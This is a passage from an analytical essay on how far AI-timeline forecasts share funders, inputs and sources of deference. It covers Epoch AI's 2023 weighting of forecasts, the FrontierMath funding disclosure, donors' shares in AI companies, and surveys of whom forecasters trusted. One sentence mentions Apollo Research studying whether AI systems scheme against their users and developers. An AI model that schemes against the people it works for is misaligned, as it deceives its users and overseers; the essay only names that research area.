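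Forethought also has links to 80,000 Hours, which published Todd's review of timelines. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill have each appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours described Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most important problems. That ranking is separate from Todd's review, so it is evidence that the two organisations work closely together, but not that Todd's review took its date from Forethought.

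People have also left the network's nonprofits for very different work. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described several departures in *What is Epoch?* (2025). Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, left to create Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users and developers. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder and Epoch's associate director, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which creates data to help AI automate work tasks.

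Apollo Research continued to get its money from the network's usual funders. Tallinn gave it $643,000 in 2023 and $251,000 in 2024, and he and Moskovitz gave it a further $315,000 between them in 2026. Mechanize is a commercial start-up that aims to speed up automation, a goal many people concerned about AI risk would oppose.

Sevilla wrote that the two new organisations were based on very different beliefs about what should be done about AI. Epoch's staff clearly did not all agree on policy, even while they shared a main funder. This is weaker evidence about their forecasts, because two people can both expect TAI in 2040 and disagree completely about whether anyone should speed it up.

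### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's most serious lapse in disclosure involved funding from a company. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch developed in 2024 and 2025 to test AI models. Epoch disclosed this late and at first told only the contributors who asked about OpenAI's funding, so others wrote problems without knowing who was paying.

OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that this had reduced people's confidence in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. He called the failure to tell all the contributors a mistake and promised to inform them proactively in future. He said Epoch would also name the funders of any new benchmark at release, keep ownership of it, and offer AI companies equal access, which it could do by publishing the problems or by selling access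 to every company on similar terms.

Forecasters use scores on mathematics tests like this one to judge how quickly AI is improving. If a company has privileged access to a test, its scores may overstate its progress, and any forecast that uses those scores would contain the same error. Nothing in this episode suggests that OpenAI chose any of Epoch's forecasts, but it does show that a list of philanthropic grants is not enough to establish an organisation's independence.

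Epoch has since disclosed its links to companies more fully. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an earlier version of its donor list, named OpenAI as a partner on FrontierMath and mentioned contracts with large AI companies. The current list adds two FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one to audit its data and one to build a tool for checking solutions. It also names Google DeepMind as a partner in a 2026 test of an AI mathematician on FrontierMath.

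### Donors' shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic early. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduced part of a *New York Times* article about Moskovitz from November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. He had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them. The *Times* valued the stake in the billions of dollars.

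Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether Good Ventures owns or controls any of the shares, or whether money from selling them will pay for research on AI.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and has also been a board observer, according to the commentary newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The size of his holding is not public. The newsletter's main complaint concerns SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and whose primary funder is Tallinn. SaferAI had downgraded companies three times, which suggests that it was not simply friendly to them, but the newsletter argued that the conflict of interest still needed disclosure, as it would if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute evaluating its drug.

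The same concern applies to forecasts. Expectations that powerful AI will arrive soon tend to raise the value of AI companies, so a donor who owns their shares could benefit from research that predicts an early arrival. A donor might also own the shares and fund the research because they already expect TAI soon, which is a reason to buy AI shares and a separate reason to fund work on the risks. Moskovitz has publicly argued against the interest of an ordinary shareholder. He told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing".

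An Open Philanthropy grantmaker recognised a version of this problem in 2024, writing that some organisations might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its research to matter most. The policy gives Epoch a financial stake in rapid progress, but Epoch discloses this stake, so readers can take it into account.

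If several donors own similar shares, their ability to give may rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that both Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to the value of AI companies, and asked what would happen if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because funding for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. But a crash could still cut the budgets of forecasting organisations that appear to have different funders.

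This exposure is likely to grow. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan argued that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' market value.

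Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new public benefit fund. These donors may well support causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. If any of them fund timeline research, the field would have more funders but might still depend as much on the fortunes of AI companies. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

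## How much of the evidence in the reviews comes from the same few reports?

Shared inputs are easier to trace than the effects of shared funding, because a review normally lists its sources. Epoch AI's January 2023 review is the best place to start, since Epoch published the probabilities and weights it used. Anyone can change the weights and see how the result changes.

### How Epoch combined ten forecasts

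For each of the five models, Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely the assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For the five judgment-based forecasts, it asked how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. It then scaled each person's answers to add up to 1 and averaged them across the eight to get the weights, though their answers differed a good deal. Neither question was about overlap between sources, so a source lost no weight for repeating another.

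| Source | Weight | Chance of TAI by 2050 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Bio anchors | 0.50 | 47% | Computation in brains and evolution; trends in hardware, algorithms and spending |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | Years and effort spent on AI so far without success |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | Robin Hanson's work on past shifts to faster economic growth |
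| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 8% | The pace of major discoveries since 1945 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | When a computer could simulate a human brain in detail |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | Eight forecasters' views |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 314 users' forecasts |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | Her own update of bio anchors |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | Several reports, including bio anchors and the priors |
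| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 40% | 738 AI researchers' answers |

Bio anchors and the semi-informative priors, both from Open Philanthropy, received 78% of the weight given to models. Cotra and Karnofsky, both on Open Philanthropy's staff, received 29% of the weight given to judgments. The survey, the only source that drew on AI researchers in general, received 8%. Some of Epoch's staff distrusted the survey's method, and only 17% of the researchers who received it had replied.

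Epoch used a different rule for each half. For the models, it took a weighted average of the probabilities, treating each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions were right. This average is the overall chance of TAI if exactly one set of assumptions is right. A reader of Epoch's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI, which might succeed whether or not the other models were right. The brain emulation model has a weight of only 0.03, so it hardly affects the total.

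Epoch combined the judgments using a weighted geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of the source's weight, and multiplies the results. Karnofsky's 44%, for instance, is odds of 0.79. Raised to the power of its weight, 0.12, this becomes 0.97, which lowers the total slightly. The five judgments together give odds of 1.34, or 57%.

Epoch never combined the models with the judgments. It described the models as rough starting points and the judgments as what people believed after considering everything, including the models. Keeping them separate was sensible, because the judgments already took account of bio anchors and combining the two would have counted it twice. But as another commenter pointed out, this left readers with medians of 2089 and 2045 and no advice on how to choose between them.

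### Counting each origin once

The weighted average for the models is easy to check:

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% = 29%.

Bio anchors had half the weight but supplies 23.5 of the 29 percentage points in the weighted average, because brain emulation was the only other model that gave TAI more than an 11% chance by 2050. Epoch's published figure is 27% rather than 29% because Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each model's forecasts before combining them.

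| How the models are weighted | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's weights | 29% |
| Without semi-informative priors | 36% |
| Without bio anchors | 11% |
| Without either Open Philanthropy model | 10% |
| Open Philanthropy's two models share one weight | 26% |
| Four origins, each with equal weight | 19% |

The last two rows count Open Philanthropy once by blending its two models in the proportions Epoch's staff chose, 50 to 28. The blended estimate is 34%. In one row, the blend has the average of the two original weights, 0.39, and the other three models keep theirs, which gives 26% after rescaling. In the other, each of the four origins has a quarter of the weight, which gives 19%.

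The 26% is the better figure, because a correction for overlap shouldn't also increase the weight of a model that few people trusted. Equal weighting raises brain emulation's share of the total from 3% to 25%, although Epoch's staff had good reasons for giving it a low weight. Current AI research has little to do with emulating brains, and the model relied on projections of computing power that had turned out to be wrong.

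Leaving out Cotra and Karnofsky raises the combined figure for the judgments only from 57% to 59%, since her 60% and his 44% fall on either side of the average. A much harsher correction is to treat Samotsvety, Metaculus, Cotra and Karnofsky as one source with the same weight as the survey, which lowers the figure to 49%. That would be right only if the four were near copies of each other.

### What reweighting cannot correct

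Reweighting can stop one body of work from dominating an average by appearing several times, but someone still has to judge what counts as one body of work. Bio anchors and the priors share an employer, advisers and reviewers, but their methods have little in common and their answers for 2050 are 36 percentage points apart. Grouping sources by funder would merge the two and give an average of 26%, while grouping by method would keep them separate and leave the average at 29%.

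It also can't show which sources are closest to the truth. Dropping bio anchors would have made the 2023 average less dependent on a single report, but would have cut the chance of TAI by 2050 to 11%. AI has since advanced much faster than that figure suggests. By February 2026, Scott Alexander thought even bio anchors' dates were too late. Bio anchors, the source most of the evidence relied on, was wrong, but the alternatives in Epoch's list gave later dates still, with the partial exception of brain emulation.

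Changing the weights given to sources also cannot remove a mistake that several of them share. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of the inputs to AI with what had happened. He found that both had come fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was really about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient, while growth of 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient.

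Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Epoch's eight weights for bio anchors were judgements of the whole model, so her warning had no separate effect on the average.

A review can also only weight the forecasts it includes. Epoch chose ones that came with a detailed explanation and were easy to express as probabilities. It left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast because he had explained it less fully. It also left out David Roodman's model of economic growth, which it considered influential, because the model gave no explicit date for TAI. The lack of a date would also exclude many sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two AI researchers who have argued publicly against short timelines but have not given dates. Even a fair selection rule therefore favours the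 small group of people whose job is to publish probabilities.

### Who had read whom

The two halves of Epoch's review overlap most clearly in Cotra's case. In 2022, she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative. Epoch AI noted that she had derived the new forecast using the same model, bio anchors, so how much it should change readers' views depends on how much they already trust that model. Staff who gave bio anchors more weight also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast, so their opinion of one model affected both averages.

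Karnofsky's forecast also drew on the other half of the review, and Epoch's version of the forecast has another weakness. Karnofsky gave figures only for 2036, 2060 and 2100, so Epoch fitted a curve to estimate the other years. It first treated his "more than 10%" for 2036 as exactly 10%. After a reader pointed out that this would make the curve too low, Epoch dropped the 2036 figure and used only the other two. The new curve gives a 24% chance of TAI by 2030, a figure Karnofsky never gave. Epoch warned that the curve probably misrepresented parts of his view.

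The link to Samotsvety is looser. Epoch asked the group for an updated forecast for its review, which became Samotsvety (2023), and Misha Yagudin, one of the group's founders, commented on the review. Most of the forecasters had read, or at least skimmed, a report on the dangers of power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, and the group had gone through it section by section over several weekly meetings. Some also gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors. The update doesn't mention bio anchors, but Eli Lifland, another founder, certainly knew Cotra's work. In Samotsvety (2022), he named her and Carlsmith as examples of people whose forecasts of AI risk he would trust most.

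One of the eight forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2060 and 67% by 2100, the same as Karnofsky's published figures. The forecaster's 44% for 2050 also matches the curve that Epoch fitted to Karnofsky's forecast. The match could be a coincidence, or the forecaster may have adopted his numbers. The other seven gave medians between 2034 and 2050.

Samotsvety checked its own forecasts for one kind of shared bias. Much of the timeline network came from effective altruism, a charitable movement, and in 2022 Samotsvety looked separately at the 5 of its 11 forecasters who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining the group. These five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for all 11, but a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 73%. With five people, differences this small mean little. The check also couldn't detect the influence of Carlsmith's report, since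 any of the forecasters may have read it.

There is hardly any evidence about what Metaculus users had read. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done work comparable to reading Carlsmith's report, and gave this as a reason to trust them less. If he was right, most of them had probably not studied Open Philanthropy's long reports, and any influence the reports had on them must have been second-hand, through blog posts, summaries or the forecasts already displayed on the site.

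A commenter on Epoch's LessWrong post was harsher, describing "a severe echo chamber effect within most of the forecasts". The commenter wrote that Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other heavily through conversation and that Metaculus and Samotsvety already incorporated bio anchors, and asked whether Epoch had corrected for this. It was a good question, because Epoch's published method contains no such correction. However, the complaint was about shared inputs, and the commenter offered no evidence that anyone in the group had learned to distrust outsiders.

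The commenter's remedy was to give much more weight to outside views, which rely more on broad historical patterns than on the details of AI. The semi-informative priors report is one such view, so this would have replaced one Open Philanthropy report with another. It would also have moved the forecast later, although events since then have favoured earlier dates.

The judgment-based forecasts are some evidence that forecasters did not simply copy bio anchors, which had a median of 2052. Metaculus, Cotra and Samotsvety had medians of 2039, 2040 and 2043. Epoch inferred that the forecasters were using information or reasoning that none of the models contained. Samotsvety described some of it. Since its earlier forecast, its members had used the latest AI systems, watched other people build products on them, and thought year by year about what might speed up or delay progress, including a war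 over Taiwan. These are reasons to differ from bio anchors, but forecasters who all watched the same new systems might have overreacted to them in the same way.

### Karnofsky's nine pieces of evidence

Before Epoch, Karnofsky had also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's work. His 2021 Cold Takes essay on timelines included a table summarising the evidence from nine pieces of research. In 2022, participants in a red-teaming challenge, who were asked to look for faults in an influential argument, counted six pieces by Open Philanthropy among the nine.

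Only three of the nine gave a probability of TAI by a particular year: a survey of AI researchers, bio anchors and Davidson's priors. The red team fitted a curve to the 2036 and 2100 probabilities from each, then averaged the three curves.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Over 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Average of the three sources | 19% | 39–40% | 74% |

The red team judged his forecast reasonable. His 50% for 2060 is well above their average, but their method probably explains much of the gap. They did not use the sources' own mid-century figures, and their curve for bio anchors reached only about 40% by 2060, whereas Cotra's own forecast reached 50% by about 2050. They thought his sources represented the best available evidence fairly well, but suggested others he could have added and asked him to explain how much weight he gave each source.

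Their verdict is useful, but it shows only that someone who accepted the three sources could reasonably reach a forecast like Karnofsky's. They did not test the sources, two of which came from the organisation he helped to run.

### The reviews of 2024 and 2025

Later reviews drew on a wider range of sources. Convergence Analysis' 2024 review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, included three expert surveys not run by AI Impacts, two surveys of the public, a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions), and the views of company leaders and well-known sceptics. It still covered what its author called a large portion of the sources in Epoch's review. Both reviews include bio anchors, Cotra's personal forecast, Karnofsky's forecast, Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys.

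Besides collecting forecasts, Epoch's review examined two models in detail, bio anchors and Epoch's own Direct Approach, which was published in 2023, the same year as the review. The two estimate the computation needed for TAI in very different ways. Cotra based bio anchors on brains and evolution. Epoch estimated how much training a language model would need before an ideal judge could no longer tell its scientific papers from a human scientist's. It used a known relationship between training computation and how well a model predicts text. With more computation, a judge has to read more of the output to identify the machine. Epoch assumed that the model could do the scientist's work once the judge would need to read more than the length of a typical paper.

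From that point on, the Direct Approach works much like bio anchors, with similar projections of algorithms, spending and hardware prices. Convergence Analysis found it notable that such different assumptions led to medians only about 20 years apart, 2052 for Cotra and 2033 for Epoch. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first half of each calculation differs substantially. An error in projected spending, for example, could make both dates too early or both too late.

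The review warned that information cascades might explain some of the similarity between forecasts, and that it was extremely difficult to tell which forecasts were new evidence and which repeated earlier ones. It didn't try to adjust for this, so its summary of recent medians counts Cotra's model and her later personal forecast as separate entries, as Epoch's review had done.

Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours used neither of Open Philanthropy's models, but three of its five groups of forecasts had also appeared in Epoch's review. These were AI Impacts' survey of researchers, Metaculus and Samotsvety. For Samotsvety, Todd still used the figures it had produced for Epoch in January 2023. The other two groups were superforecasters, whom Convergence Analysis had already included, and the leaders of AI companies.

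The AI Impacts surveys overlap only partly, because each collects new evidence about what researchers think but reuses the same wording. The 2022 survey received 738 replies and the 2023 survey received 2,778, and the date by which researchers expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The shared wording includes the separate questions about tasks and occupations that drew such different dates, and any distortion it causes will reappear in each review that uses the surveys.

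### The newer shared inputs

Bio anchors has lost much of its influence since 2023, but forecasters now draw on other shared sources. The most important is METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take humans.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a typical example from an AI safety research group. It assumed that the horizon doubles every 170 days and calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The author thought automation might then begin to speed up AI research substantially. He had little confidence in extending the trend that far, because growth in computing power might slow or the horizon might start to grow faster than exponentially.

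The AI Futures Project also built its forecasts on METR's measurements. Its model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using to write code. This would probably come before TAI. In the model's original version, the forecasters chose the time horizon that such a system would need, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. If METR's tasks were flawed, for instance because they were tidier than real programming work, that could have affected both this forecast and Redwood's.

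*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. The first is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date a great deal. The update adds two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue.

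The first tracks "uplift", where an uplift of 2 means programmers with AI work twice as fast. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

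The second method is to fit a curve relating a leading company's revenue to its models' abilities, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident. He meant that he had guessed the inputs for each method without working out the answers in advance. That rules out deliberate tuning, but the same person still chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures.

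The methods also feed into the same larger model, which uses a single projection of AI's abilities over time, now displayed on Epoch's index. The index even affects the uplift figures. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which is well above the index's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Epoch, which judged other people's forecasts in 2023, now supplies one of the main measurements behind such forecasts.

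Kokotajlo still took his lowest plausible value for current uplift from a METR study, which had measured gains of 4% to 20%. METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra in turn commented on or discussed a draft of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

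Even the form of an equation can be a shared input. To estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β).

Here Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code produced, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding, and AI quadruples the code while everything else stays the same, research output doubles. METR noted that the AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption about labour and computing power. Economists have used the formula for decades, so this isn't evidence that either group copied the other. But the formula assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else to a particular extent, and both forecasts would be less accurate if that assumption were wrong. METR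 reduced this risk by also trying a more general formula.

The August 2026 update made the AI Futures Project less dependent on any one measurement. Revenue figures come from companies' accounts and do not depend on METR's choice of tasks. Staff surveys may exaggerate uplift, but for different reasons from those that might distort a time horizon. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight, but their medians for the Automated Coder still differed widely. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

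## Did forecasters take their dates from each other?

People can pick up a date from a conversation or a blog post without reading the report behind it. Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most people who stated a timeline had done something like this. Asking for people's timelines had become fashionable, but few people had worked out their own, and people seldom explained where their dates came from. Clarke feared that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent opinions when the community's knowledge all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

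Someone who hears "about 2040" from five friends may become very sure of it, even if all five got it from Cotra. Clarke thought this could make people too slow to change their minds and lead the community to believe it had largely settled the question. People who mostly talked to each other might also drift towards the same date for no good reason. Clarke saw some benefit in that, since different groups would then prepare for different dates.

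Clarke proposed that people say whom they were deferring to, and how. For example, someone might say that they put their own numbers into bio anchors after half an hour's thought and got 2030, or that they trusted Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most. Either answer is more useful than "median 2040", because listeners can tell whether they have already counted that source.

### What counts as deferring

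Clarke used "deference" to mean taking account of what other people believe, and how trustworthy they are, without engaging with their arguments, so someone who is persuaded by reading an argument is not deferring.

One commenter on Clarke's post doubted that people could reliably tell the two apart. If an admired researcher says that AI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are mostly trusting the researcher. They may also hear only the reasons that favour the conclusion. Clarke admitted making this mistake often.

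Another commenter proposed an experiment to measure how people defer. Participants would give their probability for a claim about AI, see someone else's, and answer again. The commenter suggested comparing their second answers with the result of a simple rule, multiplying one's own odds by the other person's. The rule assumes that the two people used separate evidence, so nobody can apply it properly without knowing what Clarke wanted people to disclose.

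People who defer to others can still be right. A third commenter remembered that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a particular milestone. Their reason was that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. All these opinions may have contained little more evidence than Hassabis's own, but AI did reach the milestone about a year later.

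People can therefore have good reason to defer to others even when it makes their forecasts less useful to someone averaging them. One solution is to keep two numbers, a personal impression and a final view that accounts for what others think. A reviewer would average the personal impressions, while someone choosing a career would use their final view. The commenter who described this approach warned that the two numbers tend to blend over time.

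Some people report both their own estimate and how deferring to others would change it. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and added that deferring to other experts would not move the date much later. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Clarke's post, said they had spent a couple of days gathering data and building a simple model, and now trusted that instead.

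### The deference survey

Clarke's post also invited readers to take a survey that Kokotajlo had suggested. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves if they relied on their own judgment.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

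Clarke and a collaborator then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and bio anchors in an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a category by himself. The Open Philanthropy cluster thus included three of the five people whom respondents named most often, apart from themselves. These three were not fully separate sources, because Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Christiano, and Karnofsky relied on the report.

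The range of names was still wider than Clarke had expected. But some of the less popular people probably deferred to the more popular ones, which would make the true sources more concentrated than the answers suggest.

Respondents deferred less than Clarke had expected to Metaculus and to AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. Clarke welcomed both results, partly because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and had no particular reason to be good at forecasting AGI. But both sources drew on hundreds of people, many of them outside the network, and forecasters who ignore these sources miss those people's views. A few months later, Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety and Metaculus more weight than the survey's respondents had, and Cotra less, as the commenter Vasco Grilo pointed out.

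The survey has serious limits. Anyone could take it, and readers of a post about deference were the most likely to see it. Respondents gave names but were not asked for their reasons or how much weight they gave each person. They also had to decide for themselves how much of an argument they needed to check before counting a view as their own.

Clarke suspected that some people claimed to have their own view because it sounded impressive. A commenter agreed, and thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own. One respondent, who had probably answered "inside view", later said that it had really been a mixture of confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from friends. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced this respondent, who on reflection would have given their methods less weight.

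These survey answers are mainly evidence about the readers of timeline research, and they cannot show whether Davidson, Epoch or Samotsvety took a date from Cotra. Readers' habits affect the reviews only when those readers also make forecasts, for example on Metaculus. The survey does suggest that a few people had a lot of influence, and Clarke concluded that anyone who talked to enough people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than expected.

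### Whom the forecasters trusted

The respondents answered shortly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Some of the people they trusted have since come to trust different people. Cotra, for example, later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and similar engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thought they understood the important arguments as well as she did and had much more experience with the latest AI, which she did not use regularly in her own work.

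Kokotajlo also used a private figure from Greenblatt in his 2026 forecast, so a mistake by Greenblatt could have affected the forecasts of both people the 2022 respondents trusted most.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky opened a LessWrong discussion called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. A researcher who had once worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy recalled "a lot of deference" to Open Philanthropy's views in some communities. The researcher saw just as much deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. The researcher attributed Open Philanthropy's influence more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money.

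Ben Garfinkel (2022) made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had written in a post called "Death with Dignity" that humanity was almost certain to die soon. Garfinkel found few substantial arguments in the post and could not imagine it having nearly as much impact if someone else had written it. That dispute was more about how dangerous AI is than when it will arrive, but a trusted person's date could spread in the same way.

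Distrust can also make errors correlate. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people might respond to his scepticism by expecting AGI even sooner. They would then make the same mistake without copying a date from anyone. The commenter also worried that the community ignored whole fields with relevant knowledge, such as the history of technology. Such distrust is closer to Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber than anything in the survey, but the commenter raised it only as a possibility and had not measured it.

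### Kokotajlo and Cotra's spreadsheet

Cotra published her model in a form that let others enter their own assumptions. Davidson did so, as did Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI. Kokotajlo argued that everyone's timeline should be a variation on her model. He compared it to a climate model, which he considered much better than extending a line through past temperatures.

Kokotajlo thought the model assumed very little. For instance, someone who believed a shortage of data would hold AI back could raise the amount of computation required and make it fall more slowly. He thought it was a mistake to average the model's date with dates from other methods, which is what Epoch did in its review.

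But he disagreed strongly with Cotra's inputs. He expected TAI to need much less computation than she did, and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. In the December 2025 discussion, he recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of her 2052.

A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the largest affordable training run in 2020 uses 10^24 operations, and that better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending together make the largest run ten times as effective every three years. If TAI needs 10^34 operations, it requires ten tenfold increases, which take 30 years, so it arrives in 2050. If it needs only 10^28, it requires four such increases and arrives in 2032.

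If each tenfold gain actually takes half as long as assumed, the same two requirements give dates of 2035 and 2026. The original forecasts, though 18 years apart, would both be too late, by 15 and 6 years, because they shared the same rate of progress. Kokotajlo reduced the risk of sharing an error like this by questioning Cotra's rate of progress as well as her starting requirement. Questioning the rate was more valuable, since her estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be her largest error.

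Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't just admit that "the intuition comes first" and that they then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that he thought the reverse had happened and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. He wrote that his own intuitions still played a central role and that the model helped him express and refine them.

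If Kokotajlo remembered correctly, his 2030 date came partly from Cotra's work. Any fault in the parts he kept, including the assumption that TAI arrives once somebody can afford enough computation, would then affect both forecasts. Treating the forecasts as two separate models would count that assumption twice.

If Yudkowsky was right, Kokotajlo's date was more independent of Cotra than it looked, because her spreadsheet had done little to produce it. But then the spreadsheet also added no support for the date. The evidence for 2030 would be whatever had shaped Kokotajlo's intuition, perhaps his own observations of AI or the opinions of people he trusted. Both accounts could be partly true, and a reviewer could not distinguish them by looking only at the finished spreadsheet.

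Another participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain quantities. Drake's original inputs gave a range from a thousand to 100 million. People can agree on such an equation and know very little about the answer, so two forecasters can use the same model and still reach different dates.

The participants disagreed about how much Kokotajlo's work drew on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his later work on short timelines as building on hers, which lends some support to the second-hand account of how *AI 2027* began. Another participant replied that Kokotajlo's models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and that he was giving her too much credit.

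### Studies of the community

Surveys and recollections only work if people know where their beliefs came from. Researchers can also study how a community produces and spreads its ideas, as Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began doing at Princeton in 2022. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they first looked at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by Bankman-Fried, to find out who worked on AI safety.

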